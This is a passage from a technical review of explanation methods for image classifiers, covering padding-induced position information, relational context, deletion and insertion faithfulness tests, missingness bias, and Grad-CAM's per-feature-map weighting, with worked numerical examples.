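A filter three weights wide can copy each pixel's left-hand neighbour, so that the output is $y_t = x_{t-1}$. In a row of six pixels, if the first pixel is 1 and the rest are 0, the output has a 1 in second place and its maximum is 1. If only the last pixel is 1, its copy falls outside the six-place output, so the output is all zeros and its maximum is 0. One filter and a maximum are therefore enough to distinguish a bright pixel at the left end from one at the right end. Each further layer of the same kind shifts the copy one more place, so after $L$ layers everything that started in the last $L$ pixels is lost. Subsampling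 between layers makes the later shifts span more input pixels.

Kayhan and van Gemert describe the general case by counting how many of a filter's weights ever meet the pixel at position $a$. For a filter of width $2k+1$, the count near the left edge is

$$C(a) = \begin{cases} \min(a,\; 2k+1) & \text{no padding} \\ \min(a+k,\; 2k+1) & \text{zero padding} \\ 2k+1 & \text{full padding} \end{cases}$$

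With ordinary zero padding, a filter three pixels wide applies only two of its weights to the first pixel and all three to pixels further in. Full padding adds enough zeros for the filter to apply every weight to every pixel, which makes the output larger. Circular padding also applies every weight to every pixel, but it places pixels from one edge next to unrelated pixels from the opposite edge, which may be why its accuracy is lower.

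This effect reaches far into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, put each in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square, and trained networks to identify the corner. They then surrounded the square with wider and wider black borders. The 33-pixel BagNet succeeded only close to the edge. A ResNet-18 could still identify the corner with a border of 128 pixels, which is more than the greatest distance from any pixel to the nearest edge in a standard 224-pixel image (112 pixels). Networks trained from scratch on this task did best, but filters trained only to classify ImageNet and then frozen still carried position further inward than random filters did.

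In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary networks encode position. They froze a trained network and fitted one small convolutional layer to its features, training the layer to output the same image for every photograph, a ramp that brightens steadily from left to right. The layer can succeed only if the features at each point contain information about that point's location. The rank correlation between the ramp and the output was 0.01 when the layer read raw pixels, 0.74 with features from VGG-16 and 0.93 with features from the much deeper ResNet-152. On blank white images, the correlation was 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152, so the layer did not depend on recognising sky or floor.

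Zero padding can produce such a signal. If every pixel is 1 and a filter adds up three neighbouring values, the result is 3 in the interior and 2 at the ends, where one of them is a padded zero. Later layers can carry this difference inwards. In VGG-16 the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first stage of the network to 0.66 for the last. Removing the padding from the whole network lowered it from 0.74 to 0.38, though the weights had been learned with padding and may simply work badly without it. Islam and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training small networks separately with each kind of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with circular padding and about 0.2 with reflected pixels or no padding.

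These figures seem to contradict the swapped squares. With no padding, Kayhan and van Gemert's network relied completely on position, while Islam and colleagues' read-out found the least position information. Circular padding made position useless to the network, but the read-out still recovered a fair amount of it. The results probably differ because the experiments measure different things. A read-out has to recover position at every point, so it needs a visible mark at the border, and both zeros beside a photograph and the seam made by circular padding provide one. Kayhan and van Gemert's squares lie on black, where padding with zeros or with more black leaves hardly any mark. Their network could still use position by letting responses drop off the edge. If this explanation is right, full padding may not remove all position information from photographs. It did make a ResNet-18 less sensitive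 to shifts, with an average accuracy of 82.7% on diagonally shifted ImageNet photographs, compared with 79.4% for ordinary padding.

Whether position is a nuisance depends on the task. Kayhan and van Gemert note that photographers place sofas low in the frame and sky near the top, and argue that a network should use such regularities when they are real. But with only 50 training images per class, full padding raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, presumably because the network had fewer accidental positions to learn. For texture recognition, where location is mostly irrelevant, Islam and colleagues got better results by padding with reflected pixels than with zeros (85.0% against 81.7% for a ResNet-50 on one dataset).

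Padded zeros are not pixels of the image, so an attribution map cannot show their effect. If a network classifies the squares by their height in the frame, a map that highlights both squares looks exactly like evidence for the intended rule.

### Two triangles, two classes

Many classes depend on spatial context, which is where things are relative to each other. *Position* (Tomaszewska and Biecek, 2024) adapts an older scheme that divides context into semantic, spatial and scale context. Semantic context is the presence of other objects, wherever they are. A room with one chair could be a doctor's office or a stage, but a blackboard makes it a classroom. Scale context is something of known size to compare with. Without it, a silver hoop could be a ring or a bracelet.

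Spatial context covers the relations between objects, such as distance, order, orientation and whether one thing is inside another. A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a doctor, while a person touched by the end of one is probably a patient. A train is entering a tunnel if its engine is nearer to the tunnel than its carriages are, and leaving if the carriages are nearer. Tomaszewska and Biecek also count the immediate neighbourhood of a region as spatial context. Under this definition, shuffling an image's tiles destroys much of the spatial context but keeps much of the semantic context.

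Their argument about attribution maps starts from two drawings of the same two triangles, with a different angle between the triangles in each. A network correctly puts the drawings into different classes. They argue that a heat map will highlight the two triangles both times. Naming the highlighted parts doesn't distinguish the drawings either, since the answer is "two triangles" for each. They want explanations to move from "where" to "how", meaning how the objects are placed relative to each other.

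To test existing attribution methods, Tomaszewska and Biecek fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two tasks. On KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car, the networks had to predict which range of distances the nearest vehicle was in. On dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, they had to classify a shape's orientation. Tomaszewska and Biecek then applied five methods to correct predictions: gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) and LIME. LIME switches off random sets of superpixels, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs and uses the model's weights as attributions.

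The researchers judged the maps inaccurate, vague and hard to interpret. LIME did highlight the nearest vehicle in a photograph where it was 8 to 20 metres away, but the same map could have come from a network that distinguishes cars from planes. The researchers assessed a handful of example maps by eye and did not measure faithfulness. Highlighting the vehicle may well be correct, because a network has to find it before it can use the vehicle's size or height in the frame to estimate the distance. The tasks also don't match the argument very well, because neither involves a relation between two objects in the image. The KITTI task involves the distance from the camera to a vehicle, and the dSprites task involves the rotation of a single shape.

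The argument is stronger than this evidence, as a simple example shows. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 whenever a red and a green square are both present, and another outputs 1 only if the red square is also on the left. Given an image with both squares and red on the left, both classifiers output 1, and both output 0 if either square is painted over. Occlusion therefore gives each square an attribution of 1 for both classifiers, and the Shapley value gives each square ½. LIME would also fit the same data for both. A method that only removes squares cannot distinguish these classifiers, however accurate its maps are, because their outputs differ only when a square moves.

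This conclusion is narrower than Tomaszewska and Biecek's. An attribution map shows where the triangles are, and a reader can see their arrangement in the image, but the map doesn't show whether the arrangement mattered to the classifier. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) describes a related failure on datasets built from logical rules, where none of the saliency methods analysed captured all the information needed for classification in every scenario.

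### Swapping parts and learning rules

One of the few responses to this problem that Tomaszewska and Biecek found involves moving parts of the image. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) combines LIME with Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The method uses LIME to select the few most important superpixels, then lists their colours and the relations between them, such as "left of" or "on". For each relation, it swaps the two superpixels in the image and runs the classifier again. The altered image becomes a positive example if the class score stays above a threshold, and a negative one otherwise. Aleph then searches for a rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

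For a small convolutional network trained to recognise images in which a green square is to the left of a blue one, Aleph produced exactly that rule from three positive and four negative examples. The same procedure would have revealed the failure of the network without padding in the swapped-squares experiment, because exchanging the colours in an image of class 1 gives an image of class 2 near the top, which that network almost always got wrong.

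Aleph produced poorer rules for a slightly harder class, the "tower", which had a blue square at the bottom with a green and a cyan one stacked on it in either order. The network recognised towers with 98.7% accuracy, but Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square be on top of some other square. After the researchers let LIME select one more superpixel, the rule became that cyan is above blue, which is true of every tower but also of many other arrangements. Swapping squares was easy because they were all the same size and lay on a regular grid. Swapping the handle and spout of a photographed teapot would leave holes and cut edges, and the classifier might react to those instead of the new positions.

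*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to larger networks and photographs. Its method, CoReX, treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept and traces the filter's contribution to the class back to a region of the image. It computes relations between these regions and passes them to Aleph. In one example, an object is a teapot rather than a vase if the spout is to the right of the handle. This rule covers only teapots that face right.

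The learned rules agreed with the networks' classifications on 98.6% to 100% of the images, but a rule can predict a network's answers without describing how the network gets them. To check the concepts in the rules, Finzel and colleagues switched off the corresponding filters, along with others that the method had marked as irrelevant. In one dataset of faces, the eyes, nose and mouth were either in their normal places or exchanged. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.99 to 0.30 on the training images and from 0.99 to 0.67 on the test images. Nothing changed on teapots and vases, and the effect was small on most other datasets. Even the large drop shows only that the network needed these concepts. Switching off a filter for mouths removes mouths everywhere, so it can't show whether the network needed the mouth to be below the nose.

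Four bird experts also ranked several kinds of explanation for a network that distinguishes similar species. They preferred heat maps combined with verbal rules to either one alone. Their agreement was moderate for sparrows and low for blackbirds. Their preferences are evidence of how useful the explanations are, but not of how faithfully they describe the network.

### Hiding the surroundings of a tissue sample

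When the context is a neighbourhood rather than a relation between parts, its effect can be tested more directly by hiding it step by step. Tomaszewska, Sperkowski and Biecek (2024), in *Does context matter in digital pathology?*, did this with microscope images from a breast cancer dataset. Each image is 96 pixels wide, but its label, tumour or normal, depends only on the central 32 × 32 square. They covered the surrounding tissue with a black frame that grew inwards until only this square was visible, and recorded the predictions of six networks trained on complete images.

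All six networks missed many more tumours when the surroundings were hidden. Recall, the share of tumour images that a network labels as tumours, fell by 0.40 for a DenseNet-121. For a transformer pretrained with MoCo, recall fell from 0.84 to almost zero, and the network labelled most images normal. Depending on the network, 52% to 72% of images kept the same label at every frame width, and some labels changed back and forth many times as the frame grew.

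These networks clearly respond to more than the labelled square. Using the surrounding tissue may sometimes be reasonable, since a tumour in the centre often extends outwards. But it also seems to cause some errors. Some normal images were labelled as tumours until the frame covered the outer tissue, which may have contained tumour cells. The networks had not trained on images with thick black frames, however, so the frame itself may have caused part of the drop in recall. Repeating the test with frames of other colours, or with networks trained on framed images, would help to separate the effect of the frame from the effect of hiding the tissue.

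*Deep spatial context* (2024) studies networks that divide a very large tissue image into patches and give each patch an attention score. Without altering the image, it uses regression models to measure how well the features of a patch and its neighbours predict that score. Most of the spatial signal came from the eight nearest patches, and it was strongest in tumour tissue. These correlations between neighbours describe how the scores vary across the tissue, but they don't establish that the final class depends on how the patches are arranged.

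### Measuring relations directly

More recently, *CREG* (2026) replaced a person's reading of the attribution map with a numerical measure. A vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input, has to decide whether one object is left of, right of, above or below a reference object. CREG measures how much of the attribution lies in each direction from the reference object. This makes attribution methods comparable, but a good score is weak evidence that the model used the direction. If the correct answer is "left", the other object lies on the left, so a map that merely highlights that object also has its attribution in the correct direction.

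*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) studied the internal processing of vision transformers fine-tuned to judge whether two objects are the same or different. The networks often worked in two stages, extracting each object's features first and comparing the objects in later layers. A heat map over the input pixels cannot show the second stage, because that stage compares representations the network has already built.

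A common tool for such studies is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the image from a network's internal activations. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used probes to test whether driving models represent which side of a car's inactive blinker the active one is on. Probes given activations averaged over the whole image did no better than chance anywhere in the vision part of the models. Probes given the spatial layout of the activations could recover the relation when the car was close, but not at 20 metres or more.

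Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, made the most controlled measurements. They examined ten image encoders, networks that turn an image into a single vector that can be compared with the vectors of captions. They made each set of four test images by pasting two objects onto a plain background and rotating the objects' positions around a common centre in steps of 90 degrees. Both objects stayed upright, so the images in a set differ only in whether one object is right of, below, left of or above the other.

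Each encoder first computes a grid of vectors, one per patch or position, and then pools them into a single vector. Probes on the pooled vector could tell a horizontal arrangement from a vertical one with at least 99.8% accuracy, but for nine of the ten encoders they could barely tell which object was on which side. Probes on the grid identified all four arrangements with accuracies between 81% and 99%, where guessing would give 25%, so pooling had discarded the information about which object was on which side.

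On simple photographs of two objects, the pooled vector did retain it. Let $z(I)$ be the vector of an image $I$ and $z(FI)$ that of its mirror image. The part of the vector that changes sign under mirroring is

$$z^-(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big)$$

Probes using only this part distinguished left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy. Yet when the encoders compared photographs with captions in the normal way, the photograph that matched the caption scored no higher than its mirror image. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for better wordings, but nine encoders stayed near chance.

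These encoders match images to captions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, but the result complicates the case of the two triangles. Identical highlights for two arrangements look like a failure of the attribution method only if the network's output depends on the arrangement. For most of these encoders, a map that highlights a dog and a sofa equally, whichever is on the left, could faithfully explain the image's match score with a caption about their positions.

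## Removing pixels to test an explanation

If an attribution map gives some pixels high scores for a class, removing them should lower the class score faster than removing others. Ancona and colleagues used this idea to compare two maps of a handwritten zero, and tests based on it are now among the most popular ways to measure faithfulness. However, these tests have to replace each removed pixel with another value, which the classifier processes together with the surrounding pixels.

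### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test needs an image, an attribution map and a baseline. It ranks the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest, replaces the first few per cent with baseline values, runs the classifier and records the score of the original class. It then replaces the next few per cent, and continues until nothing of the image is left. The recorded scores form a curve, and the area under the curve is the result:

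$$\text{deletion area} = \int_0^1 P_c\big(x \text{ with the top fraction } q \text{ of its pixels replaced}\big)\, dq$$

A small area means the score fell early, so the top-ranked pixels mattered. The insertion test instead starts from an image made entirely of baseline values and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should produce a large area.

An area under the curve means little by itself, because it also depends on how confident the classifier was and how sensitive it is to damage anywhere in the image, so it is useful to compare it with the area from removing pixels in random order. The area also depends on which score is plotted. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) defines both tests with the logit, whereas *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses the probability.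 A probability can fall because another class's logit has risen, so replacing pixels can lower it without removing any evidence for the original class.

For the edge score $f = |x_1 - x_2|$, changing the baseline can reverse how exact Shapley values rank the two pixels. In the image with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the score is 0.3. With a black baseline (0), the Shapley values are 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. With a white baseline (1), $x_1$ adds 0.5 when it is added first, because it contrasts with the white pixel still in place of $x_2$. When it is added second, it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3. These two contributions average to 0, so $x_2$ gets the whole 0.3.

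The deletion test does not resolve this disagreement:

| Replacement value | $x_1$ removed first | Area | $x_2$ removed first | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.3 → 0.2 → 0 | 0.175 | 0.3 → 0.5 → 0 | 0.325 |
| White (1) | 0.3 → 0.8 → 0 | 0.475 | 0.3 → 0.5 → 0 | 0.325 |

Removing $x_1$ first gives the smaller area when the replacement is black, and removing $x_2$ first gives the smaller area when it is white. Each version of the test therefore favours the map made with the same baseline. In three of the four sequences, the first removal raises the score because the replacement value contrasts more strongly with the remaining pixel than the original did.

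A mid-grey baseline of 0.5 would leave $x_1$ unchanged, so $x_1$ would get an attribution of 0 whatever its role in the edge. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Painting part of a black cat black does not remove the evidence for "black cat" and may add to it.

### Photographs classified as crossword puzzles

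In real networks, the classifier can respond mainly to the replaced pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 patches of a photograph of a flatworm, which left a grid of black squares that looks like a crossword. A ResNet-50 classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black.

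They call this effect missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The intact photographs are spread about evenly over the 1,000 classes, and so are the network's predictions. After the researchers blacked out a random half of each photograph, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least salient patches first, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy.

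Other fillings had much the same effect, including the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but also removed less information, since people could still roughly guess the class of a completely blurred photograph.

Vision transformers allow a different kind of removal because attention works on a set of tokens of any size, whereas a convolutional filter needs a number at every position. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the patches they wanted to remove, and the network computed its answer from the remaining tokens, which kept their position embeddings. With this method, ViT-S, a small transformer, kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing. When its answer changed, the new one was usually a related class.

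Some of this advantage comes from the transformer itself. When the researchers blacked out pixels for ViT-S instead of dropping tokens, the bias was larger than with dropped tokens but still much smaller than for the ResNet-50. Dropping tokens can remove only whole patches, so if a superpixel covers part of a patch, the entire patch must be removed.

Missingness bias affects attribution methods as well as the tests of them. LIME, for example, needs a colour to fill the superpixels or patches it switches off. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours and compared the highest-ranked patches. For the ResNet-50, the rankings from two different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would. The transformer's rankings always agreed, but only because a dropped token has no colour, so this agreement is not evidence of faithfulness.

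A removal test provides better evidence. The researchers removed the top patches according to four rankings: LIME applied to the network itself, LIME applied to a copy trained from a different random start, LIME applied to the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the ResNet-50, all four changed the network's answers at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own ranking worked best, the copy's came second, and the other two had little effect. The ResNet's LIME maps may have been poor, but the test could not have distinguished good maps from bad ones, because blacking out patches caused most of the damage regardless of order.

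Training the ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out made the four rankings distinguishable, with the network's own ranking performing best. However, this tests a different network from the one that needed explaining.

### Attributions to a blank background

A black region can also receive attributions of its own. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, used photographs in which everything except the object had been painted black. For each attribution map $A$ and object outline $M$ (1 on the object and 0 elsewhere), they computed the share of the attribution that fell outside the object:

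$$V_C = \frac{\sum_i A_i\,(1 - M_i)}{\sum_i A_i}$$

The background contains no information about the scene, so it was expected to receive little attribution, but it received a substantial share. The attribution methods included Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and three others that use gradients or internal activations.

This might be a mistake in the maps, many of which are too coarse to stop at the object's outline. It might also be correct, because the black area creates a sharp silhouette around the object, and the crossword puzzles show that a network can respond to black. The share $V_C$ can't distinguish these cases. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would have given the background exactly zero, because its formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. That would be no more informative, since the background would get zero even if the network relied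 entirely on the silhouette.

Blank areas may also affect transformers. In the same experiments, black backgrounds lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 88.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 96.5% to 84.9% for a vision transformer. Part of each drop may come from losing helpful scenery, so these figures don't measure missingness bias by itself. A random background from another class lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy further, to 83.8%.

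### When the hole has the shape of the object

Retraining seems to solve the problem of unfamiliar black patches. In a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images and trained a new network on what remained. If the new network's accuracy is low, the removed pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

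The holes can also contain information, though. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network has to classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the test cuts a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can infer the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores poorly.

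They express this with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one learns about $A$ by seeing $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after the test has filled the holes. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class from the filled image, and it largely determines the accuracy. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values when the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The last term is the information the mask would add once the filled image is known. If the holes have a conspicuous colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the second. Rong and colleagues found that this leakage of class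 information through the mask was significant for popular attribution methods on real images.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. Since some of those neighbours are missing too, the method solves a system of linear equations to find all the values together. Small holes then blend into their surroundings, which makes the mask much harder to recover. With less information leaking through the mask, Rong and colleagues found that they could skip the retraining without much change in the results, which saved up to 99% of the computation. They also ranked the attribution methods consistently whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first, which had not been possible with earlier fillings.

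That consistency seems limited to fairly similar settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* compared a wider range of networks and datasets and found ROAD no better than simple baselines at producing stable rankings. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD also depends on neighbouring pixels being alike, so it works only for images.

Smoother maps tend to score better on these tests, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in coherent maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished attribution maps with operations that used neither the network nor the data. Such operations cannot add information about the network, yet they often improved the ROAR results. Across three image datasets, blurrier masks tended to do better, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD.

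A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar. If a test removes every second pixel of a dog's ear, the remaining pixels still show the ear, and ROAD's averaging may even restore the missing ones. Removing one connected region of the same size leaves nothing to reconstruct the ear from. A coherent map can therefore do better than a scattered one in these tests even if it contains no more information about the network. Coherent maps may still be accurate, but a fair comparison would first have to blur the scattered map by the same amount.

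### The search for a neutral filling

Picard and colleagues computed attribution maps for a ResNet-50 with more than a dozen methods and repeated the deletion and insertion tests with 11 baselines, including black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed a great deal from one baseline to another. The results were equally unstable for a vision transformer.

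Even for a linear classifier, the best order for removing pixels depends on the value that replaces them. If the weights are $w_i$, replacing pixel $i$ with a fixed value $c$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - c)$. For black, $c = 0$, and the best order follows $w_i x_i$, which gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all compute. Picard and colleagues also considered adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels. This changes the score by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best order depends only on the weights. Because the noise brightens pixels on average, it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and the smallest deletion area comes from starting with the lowest weights. Picard and colleagues conclude instead that the plain gradient is the best map, because their proof has the direction reversed. This error does not affect their main point that changing the baseline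 can change the best map even when no pixels interact.

The insertion test gave steadier rankings for the ResNet-50, but worryingly, this was because 80% of its score, on average, came from steps in which the image was highly unusual for the network. The researchers measured how unusual an image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. The insertion test may therefore mainly reward maps that make the image recognisable in as few steps as possible, whatever the baseline.

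Some researchers, including Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, subtract the deletion area from the insertion area in the hope that the distortions cancel out. Picard and colleagues had tested this difference with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, and the rankings still depended on the baseline. Kim and colleagues also ran ROAR and ROAD and compared their maps with the outlines of objects. Using several tests is safer than relying on one, although agreement with outlines measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

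It seems desirable for a baseline to remove the information in a region and still leave an image that the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues measured the first property by how far the logits shrink as the baseline covers more of the image, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. They found that the standard baselines that removed more information also produced more unusual images, while the ones that kept the image ordinary left much of its content intact. For most of the baselines they checked, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made up entirely of the baseline.

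They then constructed a separate baseline for each network by searching for an image that brings all the activations in the second-to-last layer close to zero, so that the last layer receives almost no input. The search keeps the strength of each spatial frequency (roughly, the balance of coarse and fine detail) at the average for photographs and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. The resulting images look different for every network, and they offered a better compromise between the two properties than the standard baselines. However, the search makes only the *complete* image neutral. Placing a piece of it next to a dog's ear creates new edges with the ear, and the method doesn't guarantee that those edges have no effect on the network's output.

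One could instead use an image generator to fill the hole with something realistic. Picard and colleagues explain the risk with a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow as most important, so the test removes it, but the generator fills the hole with snow again based on the rest of the picture. The network's husky score doesn't fall, so the faithful map gets a bad result.

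Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by steering the generator away from the class. Their method starts with noise in the hole and changes it in small steps, keeping the pixels outside the hole fixed. Each step moves the image towards a more realistic one and, after an initial phase, also in the direction that lowers the classifier's probability for the original class. In the husky example, this would push the generator towards painting something other than snow. But the generator may also add evidence against the class, and then a fall in the score would reflect what it painted as well as what the test removed. The filling also depends on the classifier being tested, so two classifiers with the same map would be tested on different images.

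### Smooth and sparse maps of silicon wafers

In some images, black is a natural replacement for removed pixels. Jia and colleagues studied wafer maps, which are pictures of silicon discs showing which chips passed or failed a factory test. A network sorts the maps into nine classes, such as a scratch, a ring of failures at the edge or no pattern. Black, or zero, already represents the empty space around the disc, so setting a failed chip to zero removes the mark of the failure, but it leaves a hole that real wafers don't have.

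They trained four networks on these images and chose an attribution method to suit each network's structure. They used Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid as convolutional networks do. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map from a late layer to the size of the image. They used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, a standard vision transformer. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the token from which the network computes its answer.

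The Grad-CAM maps were smooth and looked plausible when laid over the wafers. Viewed without the wafers, the ResNet-18's maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every class. The attention maps were scattered bright spots that changed with the image. The table gives deletion areas (smaller is better) from one training run of each network. RISE blanks random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high.

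| Network and its map | Blanked in the map's order | Blanked in random order | Blanked in RISE's order | Blurred in the map's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

For the two convolutional networks, the smooth maps were no better than chance. ViT-Tiny's sparse maps more than halved the area. Low resolution probably explains part of Grad-CAM's failure. Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 × 2 positions, each covering a quarter of the wafer, so enlarging it produces a smooth map that cannot follow a small defect.

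The gap probably comes from the maps, even though transformers and convolutional networks react differently to blanked pixels. If ViT-Tiny were more sensitive to blanking in general, its score would also fall faster when pixels are removed in random order, but the random-order areas lie between 0.475 and 0.508 for all four networks. ViT-Tiny might still be especially sensitive to losing whole 4 × 4 patches, which the attention map removes, whereas a random order scatters single pixels. Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the same ViT-Tiny, and the result makes this unlikely. Grad-CAM also blanks connected regions, yet the area was 0.492, about the same as for random order.

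Missingness bias could also have kept the test from showing the merits of the convolutional networks' maps, just as it made four different rankings look alike on Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50. The RISE results are evidence against this. On the same ResNet-18, RISE's order reduced the area to 0.091, so a good ranking could still score well. However, RISE has an advantage in this test because it finds important pixels by blanking them, which is also how the test removes them.

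Different reactions to blanking therefore explain little of the gap on these wafers. The gap still depends on blanking, because when the researchers blurred pixels instead, ViT-Tiny's lead disappeared and the ResNet-18 had the smallest area. They suggest that the network can still recognise a compact cluster of failed chips after it is blurred, which would worsen the score of a map that locates the cluster precisely. That is plausible, but checking it would require the areas for blurring pixels in random order, to separate the quality of the maps from the networks' different reactions to blur.

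The ranking also reversed on MVTec AD, a collection of colour photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects. The ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM had the smallest deletion area of the four pairs (0.413), and ViT-Tiny with attention rollout had the largest (0.770), which made ViT-Tiny's maps the least faithful by the deletion test. Yet these maps overlapped most with the actual defects, so an inspector comparing the maps with the photographs would probably have trusted them most.

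## Attribution maps that highlight a part of the image the network cannot see

Deletion tests change the image, so a classifier may respond to the replacement pixels as well as to the loss of the originals. Another test leaves the image unchanged and cuts the network's connections to part of it. The pixels in that part then cannot affect the class score, so any attribution to them is an error. Several popular methods, including Grad-CAM, make this error. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) reports 31,032 citations for Grad-CAM and 174 for HiResCAM, a variant that avoids the error.

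### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM usually starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each feature map is the output grid of one filter, with high values where the image contains the pattern that the filter responds to. In a VGG network, these maps have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell lies over 16 × 16 pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose this layer in *Grad-CAM* because its filters respond to meaningful parts of objects and its feature maps still preserve where those parts are.

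The method first computes the gradient of the logit $S$ with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages the gradients within each feature map, which gives one weight $\alpha_k$ per map. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell and replaces negative sums with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

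Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. Finally, the method enlarges the grid $L$ to the size of the image by blending neighbouring values, which turns a few cells with high values into a smooth blob.

The weight is the same for the whole feature map, but later layers can use parts of the map differently. Suppose a feature map responds to fur and has only two cells, with the value 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom. The rest of the network multiplies the top cell by 2 and ignores the bottom one, so the logit is 2.

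| | Top cell (used) | Bottom cell (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient of the logit | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the logit | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 1 × value) | 1 | 3 |

Averaging gives the unused cell half of the used cell's gradient, and the unused cell then gets three times as much attribution as the used cell because it contains more fur. Averaging can also hide a feature map that matters. If fur at the top supported the class with a weight of 2 and fur at the bottom opposed it with a weight of −2, the average would be 0 and Grad-CAM would leave both cells blank.

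Choosing a better weight doesn't help as long as the same weight applies to the whole feature map. Ablation-CAM, for example, removes the feature map and uses the relative fall in the score as the weight. In the example above, the score falls from 2 to 0, so the weight is 1 and the result is the same as Grad-CAM's. XGrad-CAM gives cells with higher values more influence when it averages the gradients. Its weight here is 0.5, so its attributions of 0.5 and 1.5 add up to the score of 2, as they should, but three quarters of the total is in the wrong place.

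*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about how well a set of weights predicts the change in the class score when the feature maps change slightly. Grad-CAM treats each feature map as equally important in every cell. An alternative is to compute the single spatial pattern that best fits the gradients and use it for all the feature maps. The guaranteed upper limit on the prediction error is at least as high for Grad-CAM as for this pattern, and the two limits are equal only if the pattern is uniform. Assuming equal importance in every cell may be reasonable for an object that fills the frame, but not for a small tumour in a brain scan.

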